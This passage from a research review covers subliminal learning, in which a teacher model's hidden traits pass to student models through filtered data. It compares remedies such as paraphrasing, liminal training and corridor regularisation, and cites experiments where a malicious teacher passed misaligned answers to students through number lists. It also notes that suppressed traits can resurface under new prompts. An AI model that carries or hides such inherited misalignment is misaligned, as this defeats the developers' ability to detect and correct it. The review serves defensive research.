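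Nobody checked by hand that the paraphrases were faithful, so slight differences in meaning could explain part of the result. Blank and colleagues found the same kind of transfer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a preference for tigers, a public set of instructions and a stricter filter. A single steering vector accounted for the transfer, as in their experiments with number lists.

In both experiments, the model with the preference did the paraphrasing, so they show that faithful paraphrases can carry a trait, but not that paraphrasing by a neutral model fails. Tang and Yen's experiment with harm-avoiding teachers is a better test of the remedy, because another model rewrote the answers. A gap between the students remained. The paraphrasing model also becomes a teacher, because the student now trains on its words, and it may have unwanted traits of its own.

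Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* and reported that paraphrasing often failed. But they paraphrased only the prompts. For maths problems, they replaced a fixed instruction about how to lay out the answer with one of 5,184 variants and left the teacher's solutions unchanged. Their result is therefore only weak evidence that paraphrasing the answers would fail.

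### Using a biased teacher without copying it

A developer can also use the teacher in a way that doesn't pass on its errors. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, have the teacher estimate the student's mistakes instead of supplying answers to copy. Their method needs some examples with known correct outputs, the *source* data. The student has to perform well on other examples without known outputs, the *target* data. Each round has three steps:

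1. Compare the student's predictions on the source data with the correct outputs.
2. Train the teacher to predict these errors, then use it to estimate the student's errors on the target data.
3. Adjust the student to reduce the estimated errors.

Suppose the correct value is 10 and the teacher underestimates everything by 20%. A student that copies the teacher predicts 8, however many examples it sees. Under the new method, a student that starts at 0 is too low by 10. The teacher estimates this error as 8, so the student moves to 8. It is then too low by 2, which the teacher estimates as 1.6, so the student moves to 9.6, and in the next round to 9.92. In general,

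error after k rounds = (1 − s)ᵏ × error at the start,

where s is the share of an error that the teacher detects, here 0.8. If the teacher can't detect some kind of error at all, s is zero and the student never corrects it.

Yamamoto and Wainwright study kernel ridge regression, which fits smooth curves and shrinks them towards zero. They prove that when the teacher's bias stays constant, the error of a student trained with their method falls at the best achievable rate as the source data grow, even if the source and target examples differ. The error of a student that copies the teacher stays above a fixed level, however much source data there is. They tested the method on artificial data and photographs, but not on language models.

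The method would be harder to apply to a language model, because the developer would have to retrain the teacher in every round and a paragraph of prose has no single correct value to subtract. It is also unclear whether the method would remove a preference for owls, since a teacher can have that preference and still get every maths problem right.

### IterCaL and its separation theorem

Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, replace correct outputs with scores. Their method, IterCaL, assumes that a program can reliably score answers to some source questions but not to the target questions that the student is meant for. It alternates between correcting a copy of the teacher and training the student:

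1. The original teacher begins an answer to a source question. At a random position, the method takes the teacher's next token and an alternative from the student.
2. A pretrained reference model picks one of the two tokens, in proportion to its own probabilities, and finishes the answer. The program scores the answer R, from 0 to 1.
3. With probability e^((R − 1)/λ), the method uses the result to adjust the copy of the teacher. Here λ is the weight of a penalty for departing from the reference model. If λ is 1, the method always uses an answer that scores 1, and uses one that scores 0 about 37% of the time.
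4. The student answers target questions and trains to match the corrected copy's probabilities.

The *separation theorem* shows that copying a biased teacher can leave a gap that no amount of the teacher's data will close, whereas IterCaL closes it if its assumptions hold. The proof uses a model that answers yes or no to eight target questions, in two groups of four. The student can't tell the questions within a group apart, so it gives them all the same probability of "yes". The teacher behaves ideally on six questions and leans slightly towards "yes" on the other two. Those two are a question in the first group whose correct answer is "yes" and a question in the second group whose correct answer is "no".

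| Student | "Yes" in first group | "Yes" in second group | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible, given the penalty | 62% | 50% | 0.531 |
| Copy of the teacher | 58% | 57% | 0.519 |

The teacher treats the two difficult questions almost alike, so a student that copies it can't learn that they have opposite answers. Adding a pull towards the reference model doesn't help, because it only moves both percentages closer to 50%. A student can learn the difference from scores on the source questions, and IterCaL's student approaches the first row. Copying fails even though the teacher earns a higher reward than any student could, so having a teacher that is better than the student isn't enough to make copying safe.

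The gap is permanent but small, at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem therefore shows that copying can fail, but not how much that failure matters to a developer in practice.

In theory, IterCaL could even remove a preference that has no effect on the score. If two tokens lead to equally good answers, the method moves the copy of the teacher towards the reference model's probabilities for them. A preference for owls would disappear if the source questions gave it a chance to show. But useful habits that the program doesn't score, such as a patient tone, would disappear too.

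The guarantee requires a single set of parameters in the corrected teacher to describe ideal behaviour on both source and target questions. If the parameters fit the source questions exactly but the target questions only approximately, the proof allows an extra loss of up to 2λHδ, where H is the maximum answer length in tokens and δ is the largest error in any token's log-probability. With λ = 0.1, H = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, this extra loss is 2, more than the entire range of the reward. The guarantee is therefore of little use for long answers unless the fit is extremely close.

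The method may also be slow. The proven upper bound on the student's shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds and about 256 times as many answers from the student. Actual progress could be faster, but Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi leave tests on language models to future work.

### Keeping the student close to its base model

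A developer who does want to copy the teacher's answers can limit how much this changes the student. Yanagisawa and colleagues propose *liminal training*, which adds a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = error in predicting the teacher's answers + λ(t) × KL divergence between the base model and the student

The weight λ(t) is 1 during the first of three passes over the data and then falls steadily to zero. The penalty compares the two models' probabilities for each token, so the developer doesn't need to know what trait the teacher has.

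They tested this on five models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Teachers with a favourite animal wrote number lists or worked solutions to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers removed wrong solutions and any mention of the animal. The table shows the average changes from the base model, in percentage points:

| Teacher's data | Training | Probability of naming the animal | Maths accuracy |
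| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number lists | Ordinary | +3.0 | not measured |
| Number lists | Liminal | +0.2 | not measured |
| Maths solutions | Ordinary | +3.3 | +23.0 |
| Maths solutions | Liminal | +0.9 | +22.2 |

The averages combine very different results from individual models. Most of the transfer through maths solutions occurred in Gemma-3-4B. Its probability of naming the wolf rose from 3% to 57% with ordinary training and still rose to 23% with liminal training. Llama-3-8B had little transfer to prevent, but the penalty reduced its gain in maths accuracy from 34.8 points to 27.5.

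The penalty in liminal training seems to suppress any change in the student, not just the teacher's trait. When Qwen2.5-3B trained on number lists from a teacher with a preference for dogs, its probability of naming the dog fell by 13.5 points without the penalty and by only 2 with it. Liminal training would therefore probably also weaken traits that a developer wants the student to pick up, such as the teacher's caution.

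Timing matters as much as strength. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 nano wrote its maths solutions in French, and a small Qwen model trained on them. The researchers then asked the student questions in English and varied when the penalty applied:

| Penalty | Answers in French, average during training | Maths accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
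| Full in first pass, then fading | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

Before training, the model solved 29.3% of the maths problems, and a language detector classified 5.5% of its answers as French, some of them wrongly. A penalty in the first pass alone therefore prevented nearly all of the change in language, with little loss of accuracy. The French share in the last row is partly due to averaging, since two thirds of training took place before the penalty began. Averaging doesn't explain the loss of accuracy, so a late penalty still looks like a poor choice.

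Ordinary training made more than 90% of the answers French within 100 steps. This speed may explain why stopping training early didn't prevent students from acquiring animal preferences in the main experiments. Freezing the model's early layers worked only partly, and maths accuracy fell further as the researchers froze more layers.

Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to test the method on harmful behaviour, but they couldn't reliably get misalignment to pass to the students. Their evidence therefore covers only animal preferences and one visible stylistic habit.

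### Blocking movement towards one trait

*Corridor regularisation* restrains a single trait and leaves the rest of training alone. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* introduces it with a test on a harmful trait. Before training, the researchers choose questions with fixed answers, some of which show the trait. They measure how instructions to adopt the trait change the base model's log-probabilities for those answers, which gives a set of weights w. During training, they repeatedly calculate

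drift = w · (log-probabilities now − log-probabilities at the start).

If the drift stays within a narrow band around zero, training continues as usual. Outside the band, the penalty grows with the square of the drift's distance from the band's nearest edge.

The teacher again wrote number lists. For the harmful trait, a system prompt made the teacher malicious, and a judging model counted how often the student gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions.

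| Student and trait | Before training | Ordinary training | With corridor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, misaligned answers | 0% | 29.5% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, owl | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, dog | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, owl | 1.0% | 17.8% | 0.6% |

Results varied a lot between training runs. In another set of three runs with Qwen, ordinary training produced owl answers 15.4% of the time, compared with 30.7% in the earlier set, though the corridor again reduced the rate to 2%. The method was less reliable for dogs, perhaps because different wordings of the test questions gave different directions for that trait.

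The researchers report almost no loss of accuracy in Qwen and a loss of about four points in Llama. But this accuracy measures how well the student reproduces the teacher's number lists from the training data, so it is weak evidence about useful skills. A student's preference for owls also fell, from 18.7% to 1.5%, when the researchers applied the corridor to maths solutions instead, which suggests that the method isn't limited to number lists.

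The study also compared the corridor with a constant penalty for departing from the base model. A penalty strong enough to reduce misaligned answers to 3.6% lowered accuracy by 12.3 points. The comparison is biased in the corridor's favour for two reasons. The study didn't try an early penalty, which Yanagisawa and colleagues found works better than a constant one. Any pull towards the base model also makes it harder for the student to reproduce the teacher's exact numbers, so accuracy can fall even if the student loses no useful skill.

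Unlike liminal training, the corridor requires the developer to name the trait in advance. A control experiment suggests that the direction needn't be exact. When the researchers shuffled the animal labels before calculating the weights, the rate of owl answers still fell from 15.4% to 2.5%, whereas a random direction at right angles to the owl direction only lowered it to 13.0%. But the shuffled version still used questions about animals, so the developer would need to know at least the subject. The method can also handle two known traits at once. When the teacher both liked owls and was malicious, it reduced owl answers from 21.3% to 1.7% and misaligned answers from 43.1% to zero.

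A trait might still emerge despite the corridor if training lasts long enough. The study cites BLOCK-EM, which suppresses misalignment by constraining selected internal features. This works in short training runs, but the misalignment returns with longer training, possibly because the model develops it through other features.

### Removing a trait after training

A developer who discovers a trait only after training can try to remove it by subtracting the corresponding direction from the model. Egan et al. and Blank et al. removed all or part of an animal preference this way. The method may not work for a disposition that appears only in rare situations, because such a disposition may not correspond to a single direction.

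The more common approach is further fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which may suppress a trait without removing it. Suppose a base model's log-odds of naming an owl are −6, and an inherited preference raises them to 3. Further training then lowers them to −4, so the model names an owl in fewer than 2% of its answers and appears to have lost the preference. If a new system prompt adds 3 to the log-odds, the model names an owl 27% of the time, compared with 5% for a base model with the same prompt that never had the preference.

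The earlier results don't settle whether this happens in practice. In the tests by OpenAI and by Baines and colleagues, later training changed what models did but left the original disposition visible in their answers to related questions. But those dispositions came from documents, not from a teacher's ordinary answers. The watermark results are closer to inheritance. Students lost their watermarks after further fine-tuning, which shows that a faint statistical pattern can fade, at least from the model's output. The safety training of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 shows that developers can restore a lost ability, but better test scores don't show whether an unwanted disposition remains.

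Reinforcement learning left most of Gemini's measured safety behaviour in place, and Anthropic's improvements also persisted after it. Neither result shows what would happen if reinforcement learning specifically penalised an inherited trait.

In a stronger test, researchers would pass a trait to a student, train the student until the trait no longer appeared, and then look for it under other system prompts and with an activation probe. These extra checks matter because the ten-generation owl chains showed that a trait's absence under one prompt isn't enough to establish that it is gone. Researchers could also fine-tune the student briefly on data that favours the trait. If the trait came back faster than it appeared in a model that had never had it, the earlier training had probably only suppressed it.

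### What each remedy requires

The table lists the size of the largest language model in the tests and the number of teacher-to-student steps that they covered.

| Remedy | What the developer must know | Access needed | Largest model tested | Steps tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrasing | Nothing about the trait | The training data and a neutral model to rewrite it | 8 billion parameters; also GPT-4.1 nano, size not public | One |
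| Residual-as-Teacher | Correct outputs for related examples | Retraining of the teacher in every round | No language model | One |
| IterCaL | How to score answers to related questions | Token probabilities from teacher, student and reference model | None (theory only) | None |
| Liminal training | Nothing about the trait | The base model's token probabilities and control of training | 8 billion parameters | One |
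| Corridor regularisation | The trait | The base model's token probabilities and control of training | 8 billion parameters | One |
| Subtracting a shared direction (Egan and colleagues) | Nothing about the trait, though checking the result requires a test for it | Several datasets from the teacher and the student's weights | 7 billion parameters | One |
| Further training against the trait | The trait and the situations in which it appears | Control of training | A model similar to o4-mini, size not public | None in OpenAI's test, which used documents |

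A method that works for one generation won't necessarily work over many. Liminal training should become more effective with each generation in a restarted chain, because every student starts from the same base model and picks up only part of its predecessor's trait. If each student took on a quarter of the trait, less than 2% would remain after three generations.

When each generation trains the next, however, the "base model" in the penalty is the previous generation's model, so the penalty keeps the student close to a model that already has the trait. Any increase that the penalty fails to prevent then adds to what the student inherited. If each round added 0.85 points, the average rise that Yanagisawa and colleagues measured with maths solutions, ten rounds would add 8.5 points. The corridor has the same weakness because it measures drift from the student's starting point. A developer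 could compare every generation with the first model instead, but a general penalty would then also hold back skills gained since that model.
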